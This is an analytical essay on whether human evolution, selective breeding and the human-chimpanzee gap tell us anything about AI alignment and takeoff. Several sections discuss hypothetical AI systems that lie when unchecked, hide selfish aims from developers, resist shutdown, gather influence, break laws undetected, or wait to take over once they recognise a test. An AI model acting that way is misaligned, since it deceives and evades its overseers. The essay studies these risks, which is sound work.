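Sotala argues that the usual story about contraception overstates the role of sexual desire. Sexual desire was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies without years of care, so our ancestors also needed a desire to look after children. Even without modern contraception, some hunter-gatherers limited their families through infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have tended to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an economic asset. Sotala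 concludes that people have always weighed children against other things and still do. In a 2022 study he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78% had children or wanted them.

One objection is that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception. Pregnancy is dangerous and takes a great deal of energy, and a woman who loses or kills a newborn has already gone through it, whereas contraception prevents it. Sotala is right that people limited their families long before the pill, but reliable contraception still changed their options greatly.

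Evolutionary psychology can explain both the desires that track fitness and the ones that don't. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that animals calculate their own fitness. They proposed that brains contain many specialised mechanisms, such as those for finding food, choosing mates and caring for offspring, and that each usually correlated with fitness in the environment where it evolved. In a comment on Soares's post, Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured brains that came to value it. This does not settle whether neural network training has the same limitation.

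The second premise is therefore true only in the sense that humans don't value fitness itself, since they do value some things close to it.

### The case for calling humans a success

Jacob Cannell thinks the precedent supports optimism. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he scores each species by how many copies of its genes exist. Humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. This looks about right. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives a 2026 human population of 8.3 billion, so Cannell's figure holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than 830,000 members.

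Cannell defines failure as extinction. Intelligent animals might have become so absorbed in other things that they stopped reproducing. If they had, we might have found the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities, but we haven't. Cannell acknowledges that there is an observation selection effect, since we wouldn't be here if our own lineage had died out this way, but points out that we could still have discovered other species that did.

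The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because there is no sign that any other species got far enough to fail in this way. Without known attempts, we can't infer from the lack of failures how hard it is to succeed.

Katja Grace makes a related argument in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). Grace says that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including memorable ideas and rocks at the bottom of mountains. Grace thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, and finds this surprisingly good for a species that relied on crude urges suited to life 200,000 years ago.

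A commenter replies that surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal. A species that cared only about art would still have to stay alive to make it, so we can't infer from humanity's survival whether humans value survival for its own sake. TekhneMakre, Cannell's opponent in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), makes a similar point about population, arguing that people developed technology for their own reasons and that the power it gave them has, for now, also produced more copies of their DNA.

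### Total copies or share of the gene pool

TekhneMakre also rejects Cannell's measure of success. Within a species, selection promotes genetic variants that increase their share of the gene pool, even if the total population shrinks as a result.

Suppose a variant makes its carriers greedier, so that they have 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but everyone has fewer as the variant spreads. If a fraction $p$ of the population carries the variant, let each non-carrier leave an average of $1.05 - 0.2p$ offspring and each carrier 1.1 times as many. (For simplicity, each individual has one parent and carries the variant only if that parent does.) While the variant is rare, the population grows by about 5% per generation. Once everyone has it, the average is $1.1 \times 0.85 = 0.935$, and the population shrinks by 6.5% per generation. The variant spreads anyway, because carriers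 always have more offspring than non-carriers.

Cannell replies that selection also operates between groups and between species, which can eliminate variants that do too much damage. TekhneMakre accepts that this happens but thinks it contributed very little to the design of the human brain compared with competition among genes within our own lineage. That seems right, so share of the gene pool better describes what selection promoted in humans. Cannell answers that the source of the selection doesn't matter unless humans score badly on the correct measure.

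### What birth rates show

Birth rates are a problem for Cannell's own measure. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and Statistics Times puts it at about 5.3 in 1963. A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die. According to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people …* (2026), fertility is below 2.1 in 131 of the 237 countries and areas that the UN tracks, which have about 68% of the world's people. Pew Research Center reports that Africa, at 4.0, is the only region still above replacement.

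In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that global fertility has probably fallen below replacement for the first time. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's central projection has it reaching about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) explains that the economists warn against treating 2026 as the exact date, because the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman. They are more confident that fertility is now roughly at replacement and still falling.

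Even so, Cannell's score would take a long time to become a bad one. If fertility settled at 1.8 children per woman when replacement was 2.1, each generation would be 14% smaller than the one before. A population of 9 billion would then take about 60 generations, or roughly 1,600 years, to fall to 830,000.

Birth rates are much weaker evidence about TekhneMakre's measure, which is a person's share of the gene pool. Shares always add up to 100%, so if everyone has half as many children, nobody's share changes. To show that people neglect their share, we have to look at whether individuals turn down opportunities to increase it.

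Sperm donation is the favourite example. A few donors have had hundreds of children, yet sperm banks pay men to donate, whereas men who cared only about spreading their genes would pay the banks. Martin Randall, commenting on Soares's post, points out that the banks accept only 1 to 10% of applicants and that customers then pass over many of the accepted donors. This makes the opportunity smaller than it looks, but very few men even find out whether they qualify.

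Women also have unused opportunities to have more children. Ben Pace, another commenter, puts the natural limit at about 50 children, through back-to-back pregnancies. A rich woman could now have many more by storing her eggs and paying surrogates. Tekofsky replies that the public backlash would be severe and might harm the children's prospects. Such a backlash may deter someone from having a thousand children this way, but it hardly explains why so many people who could afford a third child stop at two.

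Several people in these discussions expect evolution to correct the mismatch, because people who want large families will leave more descendants. It probably would if conditions stayed the same for long enough. But a heritable disposition that gave people 10% more surviving children would take nearly 100 generations, or more than 2,500 years, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. Culture and technology change much faster than that. Even if a future population did evolve to want more children, that wouldn't be evidence of what people value now.

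### Results, desires and new options

Cannell and his critics mostly agree about the facts. They disagree about how to score them:

| What one scores | Main evidence | How humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Past results | A population of 8.3 billion | Extremely well |
| Present desires | Most people want children, but few would want to maximise their descendants | Partly well |
| Behaviour under new options | Contraception, and little interest in donating sperm or eggs | Badly, compared with what is possible |

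Cannell judges humans' genetic fitness only by past results. In the dialogue, he says it makes no difference whether someone fails to reproduce because they died young or because they chose not to. TekhneMakre replies that the difference matters a lot if we want to know what people are trying to do. He also expects humans to score very low on genetic fitness once they have enough power to do as they like, and mentions that he and others hope to end the era in which DNA gets copied. Cannell calls this circular, because it assumes the disaster that the argument is supposed to establish. The charge is unfair because TekhneMakre's evidence is what people say they want today, not a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Birth rates have also fallen without AI being the cause.

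Past results are a poor guide to what an agent will do when its options change, because an agent that pursues a substitute for a goal will do well at the original goal for as long as the two are correlated. Results are more useful for judging how bad a mismatch turns out to be, and Cannell makes a good point about this. Human desires have shaped the world for about 10,000 years and match fitness only loosely, yet there are still far more humans now than there were at the start.

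Cannell attributes some of this success to the size of the population. People's desires differ, so a large population can do well even if most of its members care little about reproducing. He is less confident about a single person whose desires aren't balanced by anyone else's. He thinks that if someone in the Middle Ages had taken over the world by magic, there is a 50 to 90% chance that the resulting world would still have scored reasonably well on fitness.

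The mismatch is therefore enormous if we measure it against the number of descendants a determined person could have, but small if we measure it against extinction.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution isn't an agent and has no goals. He proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that pursues one thing although the process that produced it selected strongly for another. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that this can happen.

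Selection for an outcome can still produce minds that do not value that outcome for its own sake. This claim doesn't require evolution to have a goal, and it holds whether genes are molecules or traits. The human case shows that this is possible, but not how much of the outcome such minds will give up for other things. Soares treats that as a separate question. He believes that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good, but he accepts that this is more debatable than whether humans are fitness maximisers.

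## Is training an AI like natural selection?

Natural selection spread whatever traits increased genetic fitness, but people do not value genetic fitness for its own sake. This is relevant to AI only if training a neural network resembles natural selection in the ways that produced this mismatch.

### The argument from 2019 to 2025

The main versions of the argument rely on the comparison with natural selection to different degrees. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a general pattern in which one optimiser produces another, and gave natural selection producing the human brain as an example. They discussed machine learning mostly in its own terms, using examples such as an agent trained on mazes with red doors.

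In his 2022 list of dangers, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects one regularity to hold for "outer optimization loops on the order of both 'natural selection' and 'gradient descent'". His reason is that experience corrects false beliefs but not goals that happen to match the score. He also argues that the mismatch appeared late in humanity's rise, which he puts at 50,000 years. Humans took up farming some 40,000 years in and still left plenty of descendants. Modern contraception arrived in a burst of technology near the end, so a check at the time of the first farms would have found little wrong.

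In "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot predict what an AI system will come to care about from what they trained it to do, and that predicting this may be impossible even in principle. One of their examples is ice cream, which did not exist when humans evolved a taste for sugar. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this claim about misalignment as the crux of the book and calls it "barely justified".

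Side by side, the two cases look like this:

| | Human evolution (source case) | Training an AI system (target case) |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | natural selection | gradient descent |
| What it favours | traits that spread genes | outputs with low error or high reward |
| What it adjusts | the genome | the network's weights |
| What it produces | a brain that makes its own plans | a network that may make its own plans |
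| Familiar situations | life as foragers | training examples and tests |
| New situations | contraception, ice cream, sperm banks | powers and choices that no test offered |
| Inferred similarity | people pursue things other than fitness | the system pursues something other than its training objective |

The prior association is whatever connects the upper rows of the human column to the bottom row. The argument fails if AI training lacks that connection, and critics mostly look for a difference that would break it in the row about what each process adjusts.

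### Shaping a genome and shaping a network

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes broke the comparison into three parts. First, an automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer process does most of the design work, so engineers don't understand the algorithm it finds. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without first needing to "procreate a few generations". Byrnes doubted that developers would build human-level AI in a way that fits all three. He expected them to write the learning algorithm themselves, as the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane, and he expected the finished system to keep learning as it worked.

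Today's language models fit the three parts better than Byrnes expected. Gradient descent determines what the network does, engineers struggle to explain the result, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers questions. But Pope bases his case on a further difference between evolution and training, which the three parts leave out.

Natural selection changes which genomes are common, so it affects people's values only indirectly. A genome specifies how to build a brain, including the rules by which the brain learns and the circuits that make sweetness pleasant and injury painful. The person's values then form over decades as the brain learns. Gradient descent has no such intermediate stage, because it directly adjusts the weights that determine the network's behaviour. Pope compares evolution to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its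 fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

One reply is that gradient descent doesn't adjust values directly either. No group of weights is labelled "values", and if two goals lead to the same outputs on every training example, the error is the same whether or not the model has the goal the developers intended. Pope answers that this similarity is irrelevant because the important fact is that evolution had two levels of optimisation.

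Whether the extra level matters depends on why humans ended up not valuing fitness. Suppose the reason is that their drives came before any understanding of fitness. Our ancestors had ideas such as "my children" and "the power of my family", but no concept of fitness itself for selection to work with. Fitness also takes generations to show, so a reward for it would come too rarely for a brain to learn much from it within a lifetime. Language models, by contrast, learn about honesty, kindness and the law from human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. If this explanation is right, Pope has found a critical disanalogy. The models could still behave badly, because a model can understand what its developers want without being disposed to do it, and can imitate both helpful and harmful characters.

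Now suppose humans came to pursue things other than fitness because nothing corrected goals that happened to coincide with it. The number of levels then matters much less. The system in the maze has only one level and can still learn to go to red things instead of doors. Pope's objection therefore works against one version of the analogy but not the other, though someone who accepts the maze example hardly needs evolution to support the same conclusion.

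### Are ancestral and modern humans one system?

Pope also rejects the analogy's picture of humanity as a system that trained in the ancestral environment and then met a different one. Nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment. Each person starts with a fresh brain and learns from the world they grow up in, so a forager of 50,000 years ago and an office worker today are the results of separate training runs.

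To reproduce this with the mazes, developers would have to train one system on red doors, discard it, and use the same code to train another from scratch on blue doors. If the two systems behaved differently, nobody would say that the first had failed under a distribution shift.

We can partly test this by looking at people who met a new technology as adults. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and its first users had grown up without it. Each of them was a single training run that encountered a new option, and many took it up readily, so the change in behaviour did not require a generation with different training. But these people already wanted to limit their families, and the pill let them do it more reliably. Their wants already differed from fitness and stayed much the same. This supports both Pope's view that the mismatch came from how brains acquire values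 and Yudkowsky's point that new options can turn a small mismatch into a large one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is not reassured by the idea that each generation of AI is a separate run. He argues that a fresh system's values would depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers change with every new model. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope says he finds this objection baffling. His reason is that developers can influence a system's alignment only through things like its data and training conditions, so of course alignment depends on them.

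Both points are fair. A developer who relies on last year's methods for a new model is a little like someone who knows how foragers turned out and has to predict how office workers will. But the worry is now that the next model may turn out differently from the last, and developers can examine that model before they release it.

Pope argues more generally that we should expect the human outcome even if AI training works well. He considers the hypothesis that systems trained by reward "just do what they're trained to do, without any weirdness", which he thinks is false but closer to the truth than most of his readers believe. The hypothesis is reassuring about AI, but it also predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors, because their brains learned from different experiences. It gives no reason to expect people to value fitness, since no circuit in the brain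 rewards fitness itself. The human outcome is therefore what we would expect under either the reassuring hypothesis or the alarming one.

The mismatch in humans is weak evidence for a general rule about optimisation if it was likely even without that rule. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that optimisation generally produces minds with stray goals, in neural networks as well as animals, and let $E$ be the mismatch in humans. Suppose $G$ makes $E$ certain, and let $q$ be the probability of $E$ if $G$ is false. Observing $E$ then multiplies the odds of $G$ by $1/q$. Someone who initially gives $G$ a 30% probability should raise it to 46% if $q$ is 0.5, but only to 32% if $q$ is 0.9 and to 30.2% if $q$ is 0.99.

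Mowshowitz objects that if humans had turned out to be devoted to their genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to revise our expectations about AI, so their lack of devotion must be evidence too. He is right, but the evidence may be very weak. If $q$ is 0.99, finding devoted humans would have cut the 30% to zero, but the probability of finding them was only 0.7%. Pope says that a world with devoted humans would break nearly all his models of how optimisation works, as someone with a very high $q$ should. A high $q$ seems right, because no circuit in our ancestors' brains could have tracked fitness.

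### Learning within a lifetime

Byrnes and Pope both prefer to compare training a network to the learning a brain does within one lifetime. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the human genome to the code that engineers write to train a game-playing program, childhood and later experience to the training itself, and an adult to the trained program. Evolution has only a minor counterpart, such as an automated search for the best values of a few settings.

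This comparison has two advantages. It offers billions of cases, though they aren't fully independent, and it replaces fitness with the brain's own rewards, which the learner actually receives. By that measure people look less misaligned, since they broadly pursue the food, company and status that their brains reward. But they don't simply pursue the reward signal. Byrnes points out that he doesn't want to take cocaine, even though it would strongly stimulate his reward circuits.

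The analogy with raising children also supports some gloomy predictions. Brains sometimes reward cruelty, cheating and lying. Parents and schools impose rules hoping to teach kindness, but some children learn to look obedient while adults are watching, then show quite different values after they leave home. Developers have an advantage over parents because they choose what to reward, whereas parents can't edit a child's innate drives. But those drives also include sympathy and a desire for approval. A language model doesn't inherit these, so it has to get anything similar from human writing or later training.

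Byrnes thinks we can still learn something from the evolution story if a designer replaces natural selection. He imagines a demigod called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested groups of them in Africa, adjusted a few settings, left, and came back in 2025 to see the results.

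Much of what Ev finds would surprise her. People care intensely about the position of Jupiter and the design of their tattoos. Some dislike the drives she gave them and change them with drugs, taking Ozempic for hunger or Adderall for attention. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but they use it to explore video games indoors. Ev never managed to make them want fitness for its own sake. This hardly mattered in her tests, but it mattered more as people gained the power to remake their environment.

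The story answers the objection that evolution had no foresight, because Ev planned carefully and was still surprised. It would best fit an AI system that kept learning from rewards after release, and it fits current language models less well. Ev was also a very negligent developer, since she tested her design in one environment and then left it alone for 100,000 years.

When Pope argues against the evolution analogy in person, people often respond by giving the programmers the role of evolution. He replies that the causes of programmers' choices have little in common with the causes of evolutionary change. This is a good objection to treating Ev's disappointment as data, because Byrnes made her up to fit an outcome that natural selection produced. The story still works well as an illustration of how a sensible design can go astray.

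### What developers can do that selection could not

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the 2025 book, accepts evolution as a way to give newcomers the gist of AI training, but not as a guide to how hard alignment is. Developers aim for good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution did not aim to produce animals that would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers can watch a model in a huge range of circumstances, including ones designed to trip it up. They can shape one mind in detail throughout training, while selection could only pick among randomly varying genomes. They have tools for looking inside the model, though these give only a partial view. They can also train a model not to seek power or copies of itself, whereas evolution strongly rewarded both desires.

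Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replies that MacAskill leaves out most of the argument. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution and several examples from AI only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. That supports the modest conclusion that alignment is not a job for fools. They add that some of the complications will be hard for developers to detect and repair. Some may appear only after a system has thought for a long time, reflected on and revised its goals, or built further AI systems. The book says its message would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies" if all the problems were visible early and easy to solve.

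MacAskill's differences mostly concern these added premises. Wide testing and the ability to look inside the model help developers detect problems, while detailed shaping and training against power-seeking help repair them. None of this shows that a single run of gradient descent has predictable results. Gillen's critics answered that few readers would take the book this way, because it never carefully distinguishes one run of an algorithm from the wider process in which developers look at the results and make changes. Gillen agreed that the book doesn't make this distinction carefully, but thought this unimportant in a book for a general audience.

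Gillen's reading makes the argument more reasonable, but it also means that human evolution supports much less of it. Nobody monitored early humans for signs that they would one day use contraception, and nobody tried to change them, so the human case provides no evidence about how often monitoring and repair succeed. The book needs premises about how often they succeed to get from "alignment is difficult" to "everyone dies", and evidence for those premises has to come from AI systems.

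Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance in a way that produces successful behaviour. He adds that current models show signs of such drives, and that developers' repairs tend to hide the problem without removing its cause. Bensinger says that evolution helped researchers notice this only by historical accident. A critic of this version has to dispute its claims about neural networks.

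Another defender of the analogy objects that developers can't test the situation that matters most, in which a system really could take over. They could increase its powers gradually, like a ruler who tests a rebellious general by handing over one battalion at a time, but the general has every reason to wait. Or they could stage a false opportunity, but a person told that they were now emperor of the galaxy wouldn't believe it. This is a serious limit on testing, but it applies mainly to a system that already has hidden aims and can recognise a test, so it doesn't show that training will produce such a system.

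### Selective breeding

Several critics think AI developers are more like breeders than like nature. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" because developers can deliberately shape training. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, would quite likely have these traits across the range of situations humans now face. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

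Dogs are the usual real example of selection producing friendliness toward humans. In more than ten thousand years of living with us, they have acquired smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and a hormonal response to human faces that resembles affection. Most breeds seldom attack people unprovoked. A dog's friendliness may still not be what we would want in something more powerful than us, because a superintelligent dog that loved being with its owner might decide to create better owners.

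Breeding can also produce traits the breeder didn't want. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist called Doomimir brings up insects that breeders selected for small populations. The breeders might have hoped for insects that laid fewer eggs, but they got insects that ate larvae. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia, the optimist, answers that these results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection rewards.

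These failures differ from the one in the contraception precedent. The hens did very well on the breeder's measure, but it was a poor measure of what the breeder wanted. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is an outer alignment failure, while the human case is supposed to show an inner alignment failure. Breeding therefore supports a warning about careless measures much better than it supports a warning that training produces unrelated goals.

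Davis's dialogue also suggests that training gives developers more control than breeders have. Breeders mostly work with variation that already exists, and nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English. Natural selection favoured whichever genes spread, and many different sets of desires could help genes spread. Developers can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want, which rules out far more possibilities. Simplicia adds that networks seem to favour simple patterns that fit the examples, so the result is less arbitrary than the number of possible fits suggests. Doomimir replies that a model trained on human approval will of course seem good to humans.

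Another reason for doubt, given by a member of MIRI's staff, is that developers may remove every fault they can perceive and still leave the ones they can't. Similarly, selection by deer and antelope gave tigers good camouflage without making them green, because these prey can't easily tell orange from green. Even dog breeders, who start from a familiar animal, produced pugs and bulldogs that have trouble breathing, and a neural network can vary in many more ways than a dog. Davis replies that this doesn't make the outcome of training arbitrary, because the preference for simple patterns still applies. He thinks the harder problem is knowing which data would lead to the behaviour developers want. Both agree that developers have not shown they can choose such data for a superintelligent system.

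The strongest reply to the breeding analogy is that dogs have not gained many new options since they were bred. Humans once had few options and could hardly change their surroundings, but later gained countless new ways to satisfy their desires. An AI system that goes from answering questions to running factories or designing technology would undergo a similar change. A border collie's options today are not very different from those of its ancestors, so its loyalty is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power.

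Christiano's bred humans would face such a change, but they are imaginary, and his prediction about them rests on judgement, not on a record of what happened. Each real precedent thus resembles AI training in some respects and differs from it in others:

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning within a lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genomes | genomes | a brain | a network's weights |
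| What sets the rewards | the environment | the breeder | mostly innate drives | the developers |
| Does anyone check the results? | no | yes | parents and teachers | yes |
| Later growth in options | enormous for humans | small | usually modest | possibly enormous |

AI training resembles natural selection in the growth in options but in little else, while it resembles selective breeding in being deliberately controlled. If someone cites only one of these analogies, their choice determines much of their answer.

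### Does the human case add anything?

One abstract argument for concern about AI is that training examples never fully determine how a system will behave outside training. For example, developers might train a model to answer truthfully on questions whose answers they know. They could get a truthful model or one that lies when they can't check, and both would have the same training record. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has asked whether the fact that humans care about things besides their genes gives someone who already accepts this argument any further reason for concern.

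Garfinkel suspects that the human case adds nothing. He thinks that if humans did care only about genetic fitness, this would probably be a reason for more concern about AI. He doesn't say why, but one reason may be that limited experience would then have produced a creature with a single, extreme goal. Mowshowitz has the opposite intuition, that such humans would be a reason for less concern.

A researcher who replied to Garfinkel largely agreed. In the ancestral environment, animals would have done well whether they sought fitness, copies of their DNA or fertile partners, so there was no strong reason to expect any particular one of these goals. Once someone sees this, the researcher said, the example of evolution "doesn't really matter any more". Its one remaining use is as a counterexample for people who assume that the simplest goal that fits the training will be the one the trainer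 intended.

As an existence proof, the human case adds little for people who already think a mismatch is possible. They need to know how often mismatches happen and how bad they are, and they can't infer either from the mere fact that people use contraception.

Garfinkel suggests learning more from the human case by looking at particular values. Among our ancestors, people who killed at random often died or became outcasts, so selection acted against random violence. It did not act against all violence, and by some high estimates the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and will give up a lot to avoid committing it. But people overcome the aversion when the incentives are strong enough, a small minority hardly feel it, and it weakens as the method becomes less like anything our ancestors knew, so people find it easier to kill with a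 drone than with a rock.

Garfinkel gives this history a B-minus and would find it moderately reassuring if developers rewarded AI systems for not killing people. The researcher who replied found it only slightly reassuring, because an AI system won't have a human body, senses or past. The exercise is still more informative than the usual one, since it shows a value that partly survived a change of circumstances, and where that value weakened. That researcher preferred to explore such questions with language models, whose "ancestral environment" is much easier to study than ours.

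### Natural selection among AI systems

All these arguments treat natural selection as something that training may resemble. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues instead that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies keep and copy the ones that perform best. This selection determines which systems spread after training, so the argument does not depend on whether gradient descent resembles evolution.

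Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He imagines companies that give their AI agents different rules. An agent told not to break the law will lose business to one told only not to get caught, because the second has more options. Agents that resist being switched off and gather influence will also tend to last longer. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, less scrupulous systems may outcompete them. Biological evolution usually takes many human lifetimes, but AI systems could go through a generation in minutes.

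Hendrycks's argument applies a general theory to AI, so it doesn't depend on a single case. Its evidence is the whole record of evolution, in which selfishness is common and altruism towards other species is rare. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Cocker spaniels also meet these conditions, since they vary, they pass on their traits, and the gentle ones have more puppies because breeders prefer them. Such breeding has made many breeds of dog meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

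One way to assess the comparison is to use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development scores low on many of them. Developers make large planned changes, whereas evolution mostly works through small random ones. Companies also copy one another's ideas, so a system can inherit features from many sources besides its direct ancestors. Most importantly, people decide which systems to build, copy and withdraw. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example; it did not arise from slightly altered copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Biologists most often define domestication by whether humans control reproduction, and by that test AI systems are still domesticated.

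One objection is that a clever AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that Hendrycks is trying to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, systems would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. They allow that an AI system could become deceptive in some other way, but that would not be an argument from natural selection.

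Domestication does not ensure safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The aggressive hens show that breeders can also produce a harmful trait unintentionally, even when they control every mating. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever AI agent earns the most money could end up with agents that discreetly break the law, even if it controls every copy. Boudry and Friederich reply that market competition need not have such results, and compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, which are also risky. Much then depends on whether customers, companies and regulators notice bad behaviour and penalise it.

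Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could favour selfish and domineering AI systems if systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. They think this would be a grave danger. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich add that even escaped systems might plan their own development, in which case the selection would no longer be blind.

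## What the gap between humans and chimpanzees shows about AI progress

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago, but only humans have been to the Moon. People draw two conclusions about AI from this. One is that a small increase in brainpower can bring a sudden jump in ability. The other is that the smarter party ends up in control. Neither implies the other, because AI could improve steadily and still take control, or improve suddenly and stay under human control.

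### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

If intelligence got harder to improve as it increased, each improvement should have taken evolution much longer than the one before. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the fossils of our ancestors and their relatives.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were hardly worth having, selection would then favour a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he argues that improvements in how they worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. In a similar effect known to economists, more efficient lamps lead people to spend more on lighting. Yudkowsky accepts that this argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Another possible reason for the growth is that our ancestors' rivals were getting cleverer,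 and a bigger brain helped our ancestors keep up.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about takeoff, Yudkowsky also argues that some small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans, but people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear power plants. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it never selected anyone for metallurgy or physics.

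This shows that such changes are possible in brains, but it doesn't show how common they are among AI designs, or whether developers would come across one before building weaker systems that were already widely useful.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that the gap is large but explains it differently. Chimpanzees evolved to survive, not to invent technology or accumulate knowledge. A simple change might therefore make them much better at both, because selection had not favored such changes. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot.

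Developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes AI much more useful, they should find it early, while their systems are still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow more smoothly in AI than it did in our ancestors.

His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. In it, world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows at about 3%.

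Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human case can show. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that intelligence improves smoothly when someone optimises for it, $J$ the hypothesis that it jumps anyway, and $E$ the jump in humans. Even if $S$ is true, $E$ could have happened because selection pressures changed, as Christiano describes. If the probability of that is $x$, then $P(E \mid S)$ is at least $x$, and

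$$\frac{P(E \mid J)}{P(E \mid S)} \leq \frac{1}{x}.$$

The human case can multiply the odds of $J$ against $S$ by at most 2 if $x = 0.5$, and by at most 20 if $x = 0.05$.

The formula is correct, so the dispute is over $x$. Yudkowsky replies that theories which explain away the few inconvenient observations often shouldn't get a high prior. He complains that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then lists reasons why the one known case might not count. He wants a model that fits what happened to our ancestors and predicts what will happen to AI.

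Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that developers who aim for general ability should get a somewhat different curve of progress from evolution's, and that the first general AI system may have a simpler design than a chimpanzee's brain. But he doubts that this system would stay weak for long. It might already write code and do exact arithmetic, which early humans couldn't, and its developers could give it a hundred times more computing power.

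### Could developers miss something too?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answers Christiano in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks Christiano's argument needs two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gives the first claim a 50% probability and the second 30%. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

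One explanation Ngo considers for why other animals have so little culture, which Christiano gives, is that selection didn't favor it. Language is useless to the first animal that has it, and listeners need some reason to trust speakers. Ngo thinks this explanation is the most likely of those he considers, at 45%, though he points out that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles.

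Ngo gives 40% to another possibility, that culture isn't much use until an animal can copy accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill lasts for about $1/(1-p)$ steps along a chain of learners. Raising $p$ from 90% to 95% doubles this from 10 steps to 20, and 99% gives 100. A steady improvement in copying can therefore produce a rapid increase in what a group retains. Ngo gives the remaining 15% to the idea that culture is too complex for animals that lack other mental skills. Under either explanation, AI progress could still jump even if developers selected for usefulness throughout.

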